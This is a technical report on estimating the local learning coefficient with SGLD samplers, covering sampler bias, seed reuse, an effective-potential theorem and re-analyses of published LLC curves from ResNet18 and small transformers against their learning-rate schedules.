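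Hitchcock and Hoogland also compared samplers on small networks of two to five layers, where they could compute the coefficient at both the most degenerate minima and less degenerate ones. Plain SGLD underestimated the coefficient at the most degenerate minima, and larger steps mainly produced more numerical failures. The low estimates are consistent with those that Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues found. RMSPropSGLD and AdamSGLD consistently overestimated the coefficient at the less degenerate minima, and Hitchcock and Hoogland could not explain why. If a network moves between the two kinds of minimum during training, either bias could distort the estimated size of the change in the coefficient.

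The evidence on training curves comes from a transformer with four attention layers, trained with AdamW for 75,000 steps. The LLC of one attention head was estimated at a series of checkpoints, using four step sizes that covered a thirtyfold range. RMSPropSGLD gave more consistent curves across the step sizes, and its loss traces had far fewer spikes. The true coefficient of an attention head is unknown, so this experiment shows that the estimates are steady but can't show whether they are accurate.

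Hitchcock and Hoogland don't say why the curves are steadier, but the quadratic model suggests a reason. If the gradient noise has a variance proportional to curvature and dominates the gradient, the typical gradient size grows as $\sqrt h$. Dividing the step by the gradient size makes the chain's speed along a direction proportional to $\sqrt h$ instead of $h$. When the curvature quadruples during training, $\epsilon n\beta h$ quadruples for plain SGLD, but the equivalent quantity for RMSPropSGLD only doubles, so the step size stays usable for longer.

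The same scaling shortens the required chain. For curvatures between 0.001 and 100, the estimated length falls from 750,000 steps to about 2,400. This figure assumes that the rescaling acts on each curvature direction, but it actually acts on each weight. Adam's limit on preconditioned curvature may also help, since RMSPropSGLD rescales its steps in much the same way as the optimizer that trained the transformer.

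In a short chain, rescaling weakens the dependence on curvature, so doubling the curvature of a flat direction raises its contribution by about 41% instead of 100%. In a long chain, rescaling doesn't change the settled contribution of $\tfrac12 n\beta h/(n\beta h+\gamma)$, because it scales the gradient, the pull and the noise consistently.

### Reusing the random seed

Hoogland and colleagues reset the random seed at every checkpoint, which gives each chain the same sequence of injected noise and, if the data loader uses the same seed, the same minibatches. When two neighboring checkpoints have similar weights, their chains follow similar paths and their estimates have similar random errors. Subtracting one estimate from the other largely cancels these errors.

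If each estimate has a random error with standard deviation $\sigma$ and the errors at two checkpoints have correlation $\rho$, the error in the difference between the two estimates has standard deviation $\sigma\sqrt{2(1-\rho)}$. With independent seeds this is $1.41\sigma$. With a correlation of 0.9 it is $0.45\sigma$, so a change about a third as large becomes detectable.

The shared error still shifts the whole curve up or down. If one seed pushes the weights along steep directions unusually often, every estimate will be too high, and averaging over more checkpoints won't help much. The baseline can cause a similar error. In their benchmark, Hitchcock and Hoogland subtract the loss on the chain's first minibatch instead of the loss on the whole dataset. If that batch is unusually easy, the baseline is too low and the estimate too high, however long the chain runs. Reusing the batch at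 every checkpoint makes this error hard to see because all the estimates are off by about the same amount.

The cancellation also weakens when the network changes quickly, because the same noise then falls along different directions of the loss and the errors at neighboring checkpoints are less alike. A curve can therefore be smooth on a plateau but noisier during a transition, when researchers most need to trust its shape. Running several seeds, the same ones at every checkpoint, keeps most of the smoothing and lets researchers estimate the sampling error.

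Neither approach corrects errors that all seeds share, such as those caused by an offset, a change in curvature, an unfinished burn-in or too large a step. A smoother curve can make such an error look more like a real change in the solution.

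## Why estimates away from minima often look sensible

Despite the many possible errors, estimates made during training mostly aren't erratic. They are often close to the true coefficient where it is known from theory, and in small transformers they change when the model's behavior changes. The case for reading $\hat\lambda$ as a property of the learned solution rests on these successes and on a theorem that may partly explain them.

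### Deep linear networks

The closest agreement with theory comes from deep linear networks. Lau and colleagues generated about 550 of them, in six size classes from roughly 1,000 to 100 million weights. They chose depths and widths at random, and randomly reduced the rank of about half the weight matrices to make the targets more realistic. The estimates match theory both at the weights that generated the data, which are minima by construction, and at trained weights, which SGD reached in 50,000 steps with a learning rate of 0.01 and momentum of 0.9.

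The trained networks are the more relevant test, but they were not "hot", meaning that the optimizer was no longer fluctuating above the minimum. The labels were the exact outputs of the target network, so the trained network can fit them exactly. Near such a fit, the gradient noise shrinks toward zero even if the learning rate is never lowered.

Unfinished training could still leave the parameters away from a minimum, but mostly in directions too flat for the sampler to lower the loss much. Training lasted 500 units of intrinsic time (the sum of the learning rates), or effectively 5,000 with momentum, while none of the SGLD chains reached 200.

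The coefficients are also so large that a moderate offset would be hard to notice. A network with 1,500 inputs and 1,500 outputs, whose overall map has rank 500, has a coefficient of at least 625,000. With a million training examples, $n\beta$ is about 72,000, so an excess loss of 0.5 would lower the estimate by less than 6%.

Strictly, the theoretical value is the smallest LLC among the global minima, and SGD may settle at a different minimum. Lau and colleagues don't expect the coefficients to differ much between minima but say they can't be certain.

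### The toy model of superposition

*Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* tests the estimator at points with higher loss. Its toy model represents each of six features as an arrow in a plane. At the critical points that Chen and colleagues classify, the arrows of the features in use form a regular polygon. These points fall into 18 families, and the paper gives exact coefficients for three.

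| Arrangement | Loss | True $\lambda$ | Estimate (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon | 0.0687 | 7 | 7.7 (0.9) |
| Pentagon, positive bias on the unused feature | 0.0618 | 8.5 | 9.9 (1.3) |
| Hexagon | 0.0482 | 8.5 | 9.0 (0.6) |

The hexagon constrains three more parameters than the pentagon, two for the extra arrow and one for its bias, so its $\lambda$ is 1.5 higher. The estimate rises by 1.3, which is good evidence that the estimator can estimate $\lambda$ correctly at a solution even when a better one exists elsewhere.

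The absolute values are less accurate, and all three are 6% to 17% too high. The model has only 18 parameters, so no LLC can exceed 9, but two of the estimates do. The rule for discarding chains may contribute, since removing chains that spend time at lower losses tends to raise the average.

The other 15 families are squares, where the loss has no well-defined Hessian. Their true coefficients are unknown with six features, so the estimates, which run from 0 to 6.2, can't be checked in the same way. The lowest estimate is at least plausible, because the corresponding arrangement with four features has a coefficient of exactly 0. It outputs zero for every input, even after small changes to the weights.

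These tests used critical points that Chen and colleagues constructed, so the chains started with no offset. They also relied on a step size tuned for each group of points. Someone following a training run can't do this, because they don't know in advance which critical point the network will approach.

Chen and colleagues also made estimates during training, using SGD with batches of 20 and a learning rate of 0.005. The loss fell in steps, with plateaus near the losses of the known critical points, and the estimate usually jumped up as the loss dropped. The model can't represent six features perfectly in two dimensions, so the gradient noise never vanishes. This experiment therefore comes closest to testing the estimates on hot checkpoints with a known solution.

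However, the noise was probably too weak to matter. With 1,000 training examples, $n\beta$ is about 145. If single-example gradients had a variance of 1 in every direction, which is probably an overestimate, the thermal formula would predict a reduction of about 2%.

When every checkpoint used the same sampler settings, escaping chains made some of these estimates negative. Chen and colleagues note that the order was still correct. But escapes alone would make the estimate rise as the training loss drops, because a chain that starts at a higher loss has further to fall. A chain that fell from the pentagon to the hexagon would subtract about 3 from the estimate. The separately tuned estimates show a similar order, so escapes aren't the whole explanation, but a plausible curve is weaker evidence than it appears.

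### Scaling, repeatability and other indirect tests

*A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* derives coefficients for two-layer networks with squared activations, trained to add numbers modulo a prime $p$. For a typical solution that has learned the task with $K$ hidden units, it gives

$$\lambda = \tfrac12 K(3p-1).$$

Each hidden unit has $3p$ weights, and one rescaling of those weights leaves the output unchanged. The formula is half the total number of remaining directions. This gives 80,896 for the run that the paper follows in detail, which used $p = 53$, $K = 1{,}024$ and a learning rate of 0.0001.

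The paper doesn't compare its estimates with values like this. It says exact comparisons are complicated because the estimates depend so strongly on the sampler settings. It tests only whether the final estimate grows linearly with $p$ and with $K$, and finds that it does.

This is weak evidence because the number of weights, $3pK$, also grows linearly with $p$ and $K$, so the test can't distinguish the LLC from a parameter count. An error that multiplies every estimate by the same factor would also leave the lines straight. Strong localization or a thermal optimizer at a fixed temperature could have roughly this effect.

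The closed forms also don't predict by themselves that $\lambda$ falls when the network moves from memorizing to generalizing. The memorizing coefficient is at most $\tfrac12 pK$, or 27,136 in this example, which is about a third of the generalizing value. It is lower because the derivation freezes the hidden layer and counts only the output weights. Under these formulas, the generalizing solution would be simpler only if it effectively used fewer than 344 of the 1,024 hidden units.

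Lau and colleagues also tested models whose true coefficients are unknown. In one test, they trained a two-layer attention-only transformer from ten random seeds, using AdamW at a constant learning rate of 0.001, and found that the final estimates were remarkably similar. These checkpoints were hot because the learning rate never decayed, and the agreement between them doesn't show that the bias was small. In a thermal model, ten runs at the same learning rate would have almost the same bias, because the total excess loss over $N$ directions varies between runs by a fraction of only $\sqrt{2/N}$, which is 1.4% for 10,000 directions.

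They also compared ordinary SGD with entropy-SGD, an optimizer designed to find weights with low local free energy. Theory suggests that entropy-SGD should find minima with lower $\lambda$, and its solutions did have lower estimates across 80 runs on handwritten digits. Both optimizers used the same learning rate and momentum, and training continued until almost every training example was classified correctly, so little noise should have remained. This is encouraging, although entropy-SGD may also lead to lower curvature, which can reduce $\hat\lambda$ without changing $\lambda$.

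In another experiment, Lau and colleagues rescaled the weights of a ReLU network over eight orders of magnitude, and neither the network's function nor the estimate changed. They had adjusted the sampler by hand to match each rescaling, so the result doesn't show that ordinary SGLD is invariant to rescaling.

The table summarizes what was known in each test and how much optimizer noise was likely to remain.

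| Test | Known answer | Optimizer noise |
|---|---|---|
| Deep linear networks, constructed weights | Exact coefficient | None |
| Deep linear networks, trained weights | Exact coefficient | Vanishes near the solution |
| Superposition model, constructed points | Exact coefficient for 3 of 18 families | None |
| Superposition model during training | Nearby critical points | Persistent but probably small |
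| Networks with squared activations | Formula, tested only for scaling | Probably small, since the labels have no noise |
| Transformer, ten seeds | None | Persistent, at a constant learning rate |

None of them combines a known coefficient with an optimizer hot enough to produce a noticeable bias, and none uses a checkpoint taken just after learning-rate decay. The sampler benchmark by Hitchcock and Hoogland doesn't test either case, because its chains started at exact minima.

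### The effective-potential conjecture

Hoogland and colleagues speculated that estimates might still be meaningful at ordinary checkpoints because the estimator measures the LLC of "a different potential to the population loss", one that has a critical point at the checkpoint. A potential here is a function that the weights tend to move down, like the loss. For example, a language model that has learned common word pairs but not grammar might be near a minimum of a simpler loss that contains only the word pairs.

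*Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients*, by Chen and Murfet, makes this idea more precise. Let $q(y\mid x)$ be the probability that a sequence of tokens $y$ follows a context $x$. These probabilities form a large matrix, which a singular value decomposition splits into a sum of patterns, or modes:

$$q(y\mid x) = \sum_\alpha s_\alpha\, v_\alpha(x)\, u_\alpha(y).$$

For each mode $\alpha$, $v_\alpha$ gives a weight to every context, $u_\alpha$ gives a weight to every continuation, and $s_\alpha$ is the strength of the pattern. In a large collection of English text, one strong mode links "in response", "in order" and "were subjected" to the next word "to". Another links contexts to closing brackets. If a context and a continuation occur only with each other, they form a mode whose strength is the square root of the context's probability, so the mode is weak when the pair is rare.

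Chen and Murfet then discard every mode beyond a cutoff $\chi$. Deleting terms could leave negative probabilities, so they use the probability distribution $q^{(\chi)}$ that is closest to the original in Kullback–Leibler divergence among those built from the remaining modes. Its loss is $L^{(\chi)}$. If the cutoff keeps roughly the patterns that the model has learned, $L^{(\chi)}$ is a candidate for the effective potential.

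### When two losses give the same estimate

The theorem needs the model to be insensitive to the discarded modes in two ways. Gradient-insensitivity means that these modes barely push on the weights. Everywhere the chains go,

$$\Big\lVert \sum_{x,y}\big[q(x,y)-q^{(\chi)}(x,y)\big]\,\nabla_w \log p(y\mid x,w)\Big\rVert < A.$$

Log-probability-insensitivity means that the model scores almost equally well on the original and simplified distributions:

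$$\Big|\sum_{x,y}\big[q(x,y)-q^{(\chi)}(x,y)\big]\,\log p(y\mid x,w)\Big| < B.$$

In other words, $A$ bounds the difference between the gradients of $L$ and $L^{(\chi)}$, and $B$ bounds the difference between the losses themselves.

The first condition is plausible for patterns that a network is not yet ready to learn. A small network can memorize only a limited number of rare word pairs, and networks tend to learn broad distinctions before fine ones. The second condition holds exactly for a model that assigns equal probability to all continuations, since both distributions sum to 1. The argument is rougher for a trained model. It treats every discarded mode as an exclusive pair, and it needs contexts of more than 33 tokens under a pessimistic estimate of how predictable text is.

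Now run two SGLD chains from the same checkpoint with the same injected noise, one on each loss. At each step, the difference in gradients separates them by at most $\tfrac{\epsilon}{2}n\beta A$, while the pull towards the checkpoint brings them back together. Let $M$ be the largest curvature, upwards or downwards, in the region the chains visit. Chen and Murfet prove that if $n\beta M < \gamma$ and the steps are small enough, the distance between the chains stays below

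$$\frac{A}{\gamma/(n\beta) - M}.$$

If the gradient of the loss never exceeds $Q$ in length, the estimates for the two losses satisfy

$$\big|\hat\lambda - \hat\lambda^{(\chi)}\big| < \frac{n\beta\,QA}{\gamma/(n\beta)-M} + 2n\beta B.$$

These bounds assume a constant step size, hold with high probability, and omit terms that can be made arbitrarily small with enough data. The first term accounts for the separation of the chains. The second accounts for the difference between the losses, which is counted twice, once at the samples and once at the checkpoint. The proof may also need large minibatches, which Chen and Murfet call a weakness because SGLD normally uses small ones.

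Recent experiments on Pythia-6.9B used $n\beta = 10$ and $\gamma = 300$, for which the theorem requires $M < 30$. Halving $n\beta$ and doubling $\gamma$ would raise this limit to 120. The researchers could not find curvature measurements for large transformers, but they cite a largest Hessian eigenvalue of 150 in a small ResNet. They consider $Q < 10$ reasonable, based on gradient sizes during the training of models with 7 and 70 billion parameters.

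With $M = 15$ and $Q = 10$, the bound is $6.7A + 20B$, which equals 1 if, for example, $A = 0.075$ and $B = 0.025$. Chen and Murfet don't measure either constant in a trained network, and they leave tighter bounds on both to future work.

### What the theorem does not establish

The condition $n\beta M < \gamma$ is restrictive. In the quadratic model, a direction with curvature $h$ contributes $\tfrac12 n\beta h/(n\beta h+\gamma)$ at a minimum. If $n\beta h$ is below $\gamma$ in every direction, each contributes less than $\tfrac14$, so the total is less than half of $\lambda$. The theorem can therefore show that the two estimates agree, but not that either equals an LLC.

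Most of the successful comparisons with known coefficients fall outside the range where the condition holds. The deep linear network experiments used $\gamma = 1$, so the condition would require all curvatures to be below about 0.0001. With the published settings, the limit is 4.6 for the two-layer language model and 0.2 for the regression transformer.

This restriction is needed partly because the proof allows for the worst case, in which curvature drives the chains apart. Where the loss curves upwards, curvature brings the chains together, and if the gradients of the two losses differ by $g$ in a direction with curvature $h$, the distance between the chains settles at $g/(h+\gamma/(n\beta))$. A similar theorem could probably hold inside a basin with weaker localization, but even a small $g$ would then move the chain a long way in very flat directions.

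This may be why the weakly localized sampler in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* could improve the agent. A pattern that the agent has not yet learned can affect the estimate if the localization is weak enough for the sampler to start learning it.

The theorem also neither assumes nor proves that the checkpoint is a minimum of the simplified loss $L^{(\chi)}$. Chen and Murfet write that they "do not completely resolve" whether this explains the estimator's success. They say only that a checkpoint is more likely to be a local minimum of the simplified loss than of the full one.

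### Optimizer noise in learned directions

Even this weaker claim applies mainly to patterns that the model has not learned. Optimizer noise, by contrast, displaces weights in directions that already affect the model's predictions. The gradients in those directions are not small, and discarding weak modes doesn't remove them.

To see the difference, take a loss with two directions:

$$L = \tfrac12 h w_1^2 - g w_2, \qquad L^{(\chi)} = \tfrac12 h w_1^2.$$

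The first direction belongs to a learned pattern, and the second has a slight slope towards a pattern that the model has not yet learned. We use the Pythia settings with $h = 20$ and $g = 0.1$, and suppose that noise has left the checkpoint at $w_1 = 0.045$, where the excess loss from the first direction is about 0.02. The curvature satisfies the theorem's condition.

The unlearned slope lowers the estimate by $(n\beta g)^2/\gamma$, or about 0.003. The offset in the learned direction lowers it by about 0.13, from 0.20 to 0.07. Both losses contain the same learned direction, so the estimates for $L$ and $L^{(\chi)}$ have the same error of 0.13. They agree to within 0.003, as we would expect from the theorem, but neither is close to the estimate at the minimum.

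Noise moves the weights to a different point at every step, so placing the minimum exactly at the noisy checkpoint would require a different potential for each checkpoint. Each potential would describe the latest fluctuation as well as what the model has learned.

Chen and Murfet also mention a related effect in physics, where a Langevin sampler with finite steps samples a modified distribution. This doesn't solve the problem either. For a quadratic loss, larger steps widen the distribution but leave its center between the checkpoint and the minimum, so the minimum doesn't move to the checkpoint.

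The mode account is also less convincing while the model is still learning a pattern. If we keep that pattern in $L^{(\chi)}$, the checkpoint is not at a minimum, because the loss can still fall. If we discard it, we leave out a gradient that is no longer negligible, so $A$ becomes large and the bound weakens. The account therefore works best on plateaus, when the model has finished learning some patterns and barely begun others, but researchers are often more interested in the transitions between plateaus.

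### Resolution and the learning-rate schedule

Chen and Murfet interpret the inverse temperature $\beta$ as a resolution setting. At a higher $\beta$, the same bound requires smaller values of $A$ and $B$, so the simplified distribution must keep more of the weak modes. At a lower $\beta$, we can discard more of them, and the estimate reflects coarser patterns. A rare pair of words might therefore affect the estimate only when $\beta$ is high. This interpretation is reasonable, but the theorem gives only an upper bound, and a loose bound doesn't show that the estimator detects the weaker patterns.

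Raising $\beta$ also magnifies the effect of optimizer noise on the estimate. Suppose we want to detect a pattern that changes the loss by 0.001. The second term of the bound, $2n\beta B$, reaches 1 at $n\beta = 500$. At that setting, the excess loss of 0.066 inferred earlier for GPT-2 small at its peak learning rate could lower the estimate by up to 33. At $n\beta = 10$, the same excess loss could lower it by at most 0.66. A low $n\beta$ may therefore be enough to make estimates from hot checkpoints look sensible, whether or not an effective potential exists.

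Under the mode account, a rise in $\hat\lambda$ as the learning rate decays can have several causes. The model may have learned weaker patterns that the noise had obscured, which would change the appropriate cutoff $\chi$. The weights may instead have moved closer to the minimum for patterns the model had already learned, which would raise both $\hat\lambda$ and $\hat\lambda^{(\chi)}$ without changing the cutoff. An increase in curvature along those learned directions would have the same effect. The theorem compares two losses at one checkpoint and doesn't involve the learning rate, so it can't be used to determine which of these happened between two checkpoints.

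## Published LLC curves read against their learning rates

Lau et al. and Hoogland et al. report their learning rates, sampler settings and losses in enough detail to calculate how much the optimizer could have changed their estimates. Unless a source is credited, the bounds and splits below are this report's own calculations from those numbers.

### ResNet18 at five learning rates

Lau and colleagues trained ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 with plain SGD at fixed learning rates of 0.005, 0.01, 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2. They used five random seeds per rate, trained each run for 30,000 steps with a batch size of 512, and estimated the LLC every 1,000 steps. Higher learning rates gave lower LLC estimates and higher test accuracy.

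An offset probably can't explain the late part of these curves. The cross-entropy loss is never negative, so the offset lowers the estimate by at most $n\beta$ times the training loss. With $n\beta$ at about 4,600, this bound is about 46 at a training loss of 0.01 and 4.6 at 0.001. Lau and colleagues report that the training loss reached zero in most runs. Early in training, when the loss is near 1, the bound is in the thousands, which is too large to rule out an offset as the explanation.

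An offset would also have shifted the estimates in the wrong direction. If the loss could still have fallen at the end of some runs, those were most likely the runs with low learning rates. The offset would then have lowered their estimates, but their estimates were the highest.

Curvature is a better candidate, since it falls as a network becomes more confident in its correct answers, and a higher learning rate speeds this up. The simplest example is a single weight $w$ with loss $L = e^{-w}$. Gradient descent gives $L \approx 1/t$, where $t$ is the intrinsic time (the sum of the learning rates so far). The curvature is also $e^{-w}$, so it falls as $1/t$. After 30,000 steps, $t$ is 150 at the lowest learning rate and 6,000 at the highest, which makes the curvature 40 times lower at the highest rate.

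With the ResNet18 sampler settings, a flat direction contributes to the estimate in proportion to its curvature. Two networks that classify the training images identically could therefore have very different estimates just because one trained for longer in intrinsic time. A real network won't follow the $1/t$ law exactly, but the effect has the right sign and could be large.

Lau and colleagues varied the batch size from 16 to 1,024 at a learning rate of 0.01 for 100,000 steps, so every run had an intrinsic time of 1,000. Smaller batches still gave lower estimates, so elapsed training can't be the whole explanation, and gradient noise must have some effect.

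One possibility is that noise leads SGD to a more degenerate solution, as Lau and colleagues believe. Another is that noise makes the weights larger. ResNet18 normalizes the output of each convolution, so multiplying the convolution's weights by a positive constant leaves the network's function unchanged. The gradient is therefore perpendicular to the weights, and each step of plain SGD slightly increases their norm, by an amount that grows with the learning rate and the noise. Doubling the weights divides the loss's curvature with respect to them by four, which lowers the estimate from a short sampling chain even though the LLC doesn't change.

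A high learning rate, a small batch and strong momentum would all lower the curvature in this way, and Lau and colleagues found lower estimates in all three cases. To test momentum, they raised it from 0 to 0.9 at a learning rate of 0.05, which is equivalent to raising the learning rate to 0.5. Both the elapsed-time effect and the weight-growth effect predict the drop they saw in the estimate.

They also varied an explicit penalty on the squared size of the weights, $\alpha\lVert w\rVert^2$, from $\alpha = 0$ to $\alpha = 0.1$. Stronger penalties gave lower estimates. An offset could explain this, since the sampler used the loss without the penalty. Growing weights can't be the reason, because the penalty shrinks them, which should raise the curvature of normalized layers.

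Where the pull of the penalty balances that of the loss, the gradient of the unpenalized loss is $-2\alpha w$, so the sampling chain starts on a slope. With this experiment's sampler settings, and ignoring curvature, moving down that slope lowers the estimate by about 41 per unit of squared weight norm at $\alpha = 0.1$, and by 0.4 at $\alpha = 0.01$. This applies only to weights that can reach such a balance, such as those of the final classifier, and the total reduction can't exceed $n\beta$ times the training loss. But a strong penalty keeps the training loss above zero, so an offset is a serious alternative explanation in this experiment, though a weak one in the others.

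Curvature can strongly affect a published estimate, as a much simpler experiment shows. In *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, Lakkapragada (2025) fitted polynomials of degree 1 to 1,000 to 500 data points, with inputs from the interval between $-1$ and $1$ or from one of two narrower intervals. The estimates were below the theoretical value, and they were lower for narrower intervals. Lakkapragada suggests that different coefficients can produce the same function on a narrow interval, which would make the model more degenerate.

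That can't be right for degrees below 500, because two different polynomials of those degrees can't agree at 500 distinct points. Halving the interval is equivalent to rescaling the coefficients, which leaves $\lambda$ unchanged but reduces the curvature, by a factor of about a million for the coefficient of $x^{10}$. The sampler then behaves as if the high-degree coefficients had no effect on the loss.

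The ResNet18 networks differed in test accuracy, so they differed in more than scale. But a network can generalize better without having a lower $\lambda$, and the published curves don't show which of the two changes lowered the estimates.

### The regression transformer's one-cycle schedule

Hoogland and colleagues' regression transformer is better for studying a schedule, because its learning rate rose and fell within a single run. The model has two layers and 51,717 weights. Each training sequence contains eight input–output pairs from a hidden linear rule, and the model predicts each output from the pairs before it. They trained it with Adam for 500,000 steps, with new data in every batch and no weight decay.

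The learning rate rose linearly to 0.003 at step 250,000 and then fell linearly. The paper doesn't list the starting rate. By default, PyTorch's *OneCycleLR* starts at 1/25 of the peak, which would be 0.00012, and ends at 1/10,000 of the starting rate. The learning rates in the table below are based on these defaults. If the schedule started from zero, only the first two would change noticeably, to about 0.00001 and 0.0005.

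Hoogland and colleagues divide this run into five stages too, and report how much the estimate and the test loss changed in each. This is enough to split every change in the estimate into two parts. By the formula for $\hat\lambda$,

$$\Delta\hat\lambda = n\beta\,\Delta(\text{average sampled loss}) - n\beta\,\Delta(\text{checkpoint loss}).$$

The second term follows from the reported loss, and the first is the remainder. The split assumes only that the test loss changed by the same amount as the loss the sampler used, which is reasonable when the model never sees the same example twice. It doesn't depend on the quadratic model.

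| Stage | Ends at step | Learning rate at end | Change in $\hat\lambda$ | Part from checkpoint loss | Part from sampled loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.00013 | +21.4 | +21.3 | +0.1 |
| 2 | 40,000 | 0.00058 | +149 | +147 | +2 |
| 3 | 126,000 | 0.0016 | −12.3 | +4.7 | −17.0 |
| 4 | 320,000 | 0.0022 | −44.1 | +3.3 | −47.4 |
| 5 | 500,000 | about 0 | +3.56 | +1.9 | +1.6 |

### Why the estimate rises in the first two stages

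In the first two stages, the checkpoint loss fell by 2.53, while the average sampled loss changed by only about 0.02. The estimate therefore rose by almost exactly $n\beta$ times the fall in the checkpoint loss. The network was learning to use the examples in its context, but the sampled networks performed no better than those sampled at the start of training.

The likely reason is that the sampler moves too far. At $\gamma = 13.3$, a weight that the loss doesn't constrain spreads about 0.27 in either direction. Noise of that size in tens of thousands of weights could easily destroy what the network has learned. Ji and colleagues report the same problem in large language models.

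During these two stages, the LLC curve is therefore little more than the loss curve turned upside down. This may be why Hoogland and colleagues found the boundaries at steps 1,000 and 40,000 clearly visible in the loss. If the sampled networks always fall back to the performance of an untrained one, $\hat\lambda$ also can't rise much above $n\beta$ times the total improvement in the loss, which is 169 here, however large $\lambda$ is.

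The schedule had little effect on this rise. The learning rate was increasing, which should have lowered the estimate slightly.

### Why it falls in the next two

The LLC estimate fell by a total of 56.4 over the third and fourth stages. This fall is more informative because the drop in checkpoint loss alone would have raised the estimate. The sampled loss dropped by almost 1 while the checkpoint loss dropped by only 0.12, so the network had become much more robust to the sampler's noise.

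The learning rate is unlikely to explain the whole fall in the estimate, although it rose from 0.00058 to its peak of 0.003 during that fall. An offset large enough to explain the whole fall would require the excess loss to grow by 0.85, and most of that excess should have disappeared when the learning rate went to zero. The loss fell by only 0.029 in the last stage.

We can estimate the offset from that 0.029 if we assume that all of it came from the weights settling and that the excess loss is proportional to the learning rate. The offset would then lower the LLC estimate by 0.5 at step 40,000 and by 1.9 at step 320,000. The difference of 1.4 is 2.5% of the observed fall.

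The timing is also evidence against the offset. A bias caused by the current learning rate should reverse as the rate falls. The learning rate peaked at step 250,000, but the estimate kept falling for another 70,000 steps while the rate dropped by more than a quarter. The checkpoints are at most about 5,000 steps apart, so their spacing doesn't explain the delay. When the rate then fell to zero, the estimate recovered only 6% of what it had lost.

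The available measurements give only weak support to the possibility that lower curvature lasted longer. Hoogland and colleagues tracked the Hessian's trace and largest eigenvalues over the same run. The curvature began to fall at about step 20,000, while the estimate was still rising, and kept falling through the first part of the third stage. It began to rise at about step 120,000, so the largest fall in the estimate happened while the measured curvature was increasing.

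This doesn't rule out curvature completely. A few steep directions dominate both Hessian measures, and these directions already contribute close to their full $\tfrac12$ to the estimate. The flatter directions could have become flatter without lowering the trace. The sampler also moves so far that the curvature at the checkpoint may poorly predict the losses along its path. For example, if the weights had grown, noise of a fixed size would have disrupted them less, and the model had no weight decay to stop them from growing.

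### The collapse of the normalization weights

Hoogland and colleagues favor a structural explanation. Before producing its prediction, the transformer normalizes a vector of 64 numbers and multiplies each one by a learned weight. During the third and fourth stages, many of these weights went to zero, along with the output weights for the same positions, so the prediction came to depend on only a handful of the 64 positions. In the fourth stage, the collapse spread to earlier layers, especially the normalization before the first attention layer.

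This evidence comes directly from the weights, so the sampler can't have produced it. Hoogland and colleagues conjecture that the collapse explains part of the fall, because the output no longer depends on many of the other weights. They acknowledge that their argument requires the weights to reach exactly zero and that they haven't shown a causal link.

The effect could be large. By their reasoning, when a linear map loses one dimension of its input, the weights acting on that dimension no longer affect the output, and $\lambda$ falls by up to half the number of those weights. The first attention layer has 192 such weights for each input dimension, so losing one dimension completely could lower $\lambda$ by as much as 96. In practice the dimension is only partly lost, and the attention weights are already partly redundant, so the true reduction would be smaller.

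However, a collapse can also lower the estimate without changing $\lambda$. Take one normalization weight $w_1$ and the output weight $w_2$ that multiplies it, with loss

$$L = \tfrac12(w_1w_2 - c)^2.$$

If $c = 1$, the minima form a curve with one quadratic direction and one flat one, so $\lambda = \tfrac12$. If $c = 0$ and both weights have collapsed to zero, the loss is $\tfrac12 w_1^2w_2^2$. Its low-loss region is a cross, and $\lambda$ is again $\tfrac12$. (The multiplicity $m$ rises from 1 to 2, but that affects only the logarithm in the volume formula.)

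With the regression transformer's sampler settings and a long chain, the estimate is about 0.45 at $w_1 = w_2 = 1$ and 0.09 after the collapse. The localization holds both weights near zero, where their product is tiny, and the sampler rarely reaches the region where the loss rises. If all 64 pairs in the final layer behaved like this, the estimate would fall by about 23 while $\lambda$ stayed the same. The rest of the fall would have to come from other weights.

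The fall in the third and fourth stages therefore probably reflects a real and lasting change in the network, though $\lambda$ may not have changed by the same amount.

The schedule may still have helped cause that change. Adam moves each weight by roughly the learning rate at every step, so the sum of the learning rates over a stage indicates how far the weights could travel. This sum is 14 for the first two stages together, 93 for the third and 464 for the fourth. Per unit of this sum, the estimate fell by 0.13 in the third stage and 0.10 in the fourth. We would expect the fourth stage's much larger total fall if a single slow process ran through both stages and the schedule set its speed.

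In the last stage the sum is another 194, yet the estimate didn't fall further. Either the collapse had finished by then or it needed a high learning rate to continue. A run with the same total but a lower peak learning rate could distinguish these explanations.

### The rise in the last stage

The estimate rose by 3.56 as the learning rate fell from 0.0022 to zero. The shrinking offset and a rise in curvature would both increase the estimate. The loss fell by 0.029, which accounts for 1.9 of the increase. The offset can explain at most that much unless the loss at the underlying minimum was rising, and it explains less if continued learning also lowered the loss. The remaining 1.6 comes from a higher sampled loss, which we would expect if the curvature had increased.

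These numbers are small compared with the sampling error. Hoogland and colleagues report a standard deviation of 4.2 between estimates made with different seeds, averaged over training. Because they reuse the same seed at every checkpoint, the error in the difference between two checkpoints should be smaller, perhaps 1.9 if errors at neighboring checkpoints have a correlation of 0.9. They found a fifth stage in all five of their training runs, so the rise is probably real, but the data are too noisy to divide it between causes.

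The size of each change also depends on where the stages begin and end. Hoogland and colleagues smooth the curve, calculate its slope against the logarithm of the training step, and place a boundary wherever the slope is close enough to zero. The curve changes direction at steps 40,000 and 320,000, so any reasonable method would put a boundary near each. At step 126,000 it only flattens briefly on the way down. A different tolerance could move or remove that boundary, which would change the figures of 12.3 and 44.1 but not their total.

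The method used to detect transitions can reverse the direction of a fitted trend. In 60 runs of the toy model of superposition, Lakkapragada looked for a relationship between the change in free energy from one transition to the next and the time between them. The fitted line sloped upwards when the detection method smoothed the loss first, and downwards when it didn't.

### The language model at a constant learning rate

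Hoogland and colleagues trained their other model, the two-layer language model, with AdamW for 50,000 steps at a constant learning rate of 0.001, with no warmup. Its LLC curve also rises and falls, although none of its stages can come from a changing learning rate. The same split, with $n\beta = 21.7$, gives the following.

| Stage | Ends at step | Change in $\hat\lambda$ | Part from checkpoint loss | Part from sampled loss |
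|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 900 | +26.4 | +50.6 | −24.2 |
| 2 | 6,500 | +22.5 | +26.5 | −4.0 |
| 3 | 8,500 | −1.57 | +3.9 | −5.5 |
| 4 | 17,000 | +8.62 | +8.7 | −0.1 |
| 5 | 50,000 | +1.77 | +7.4 | −5.6 |

In the first stage, the model learned which tokens tend to follow which. The sampled networks kept about half of the improvement in the loss, so this knowledge was fairly robust to noise.

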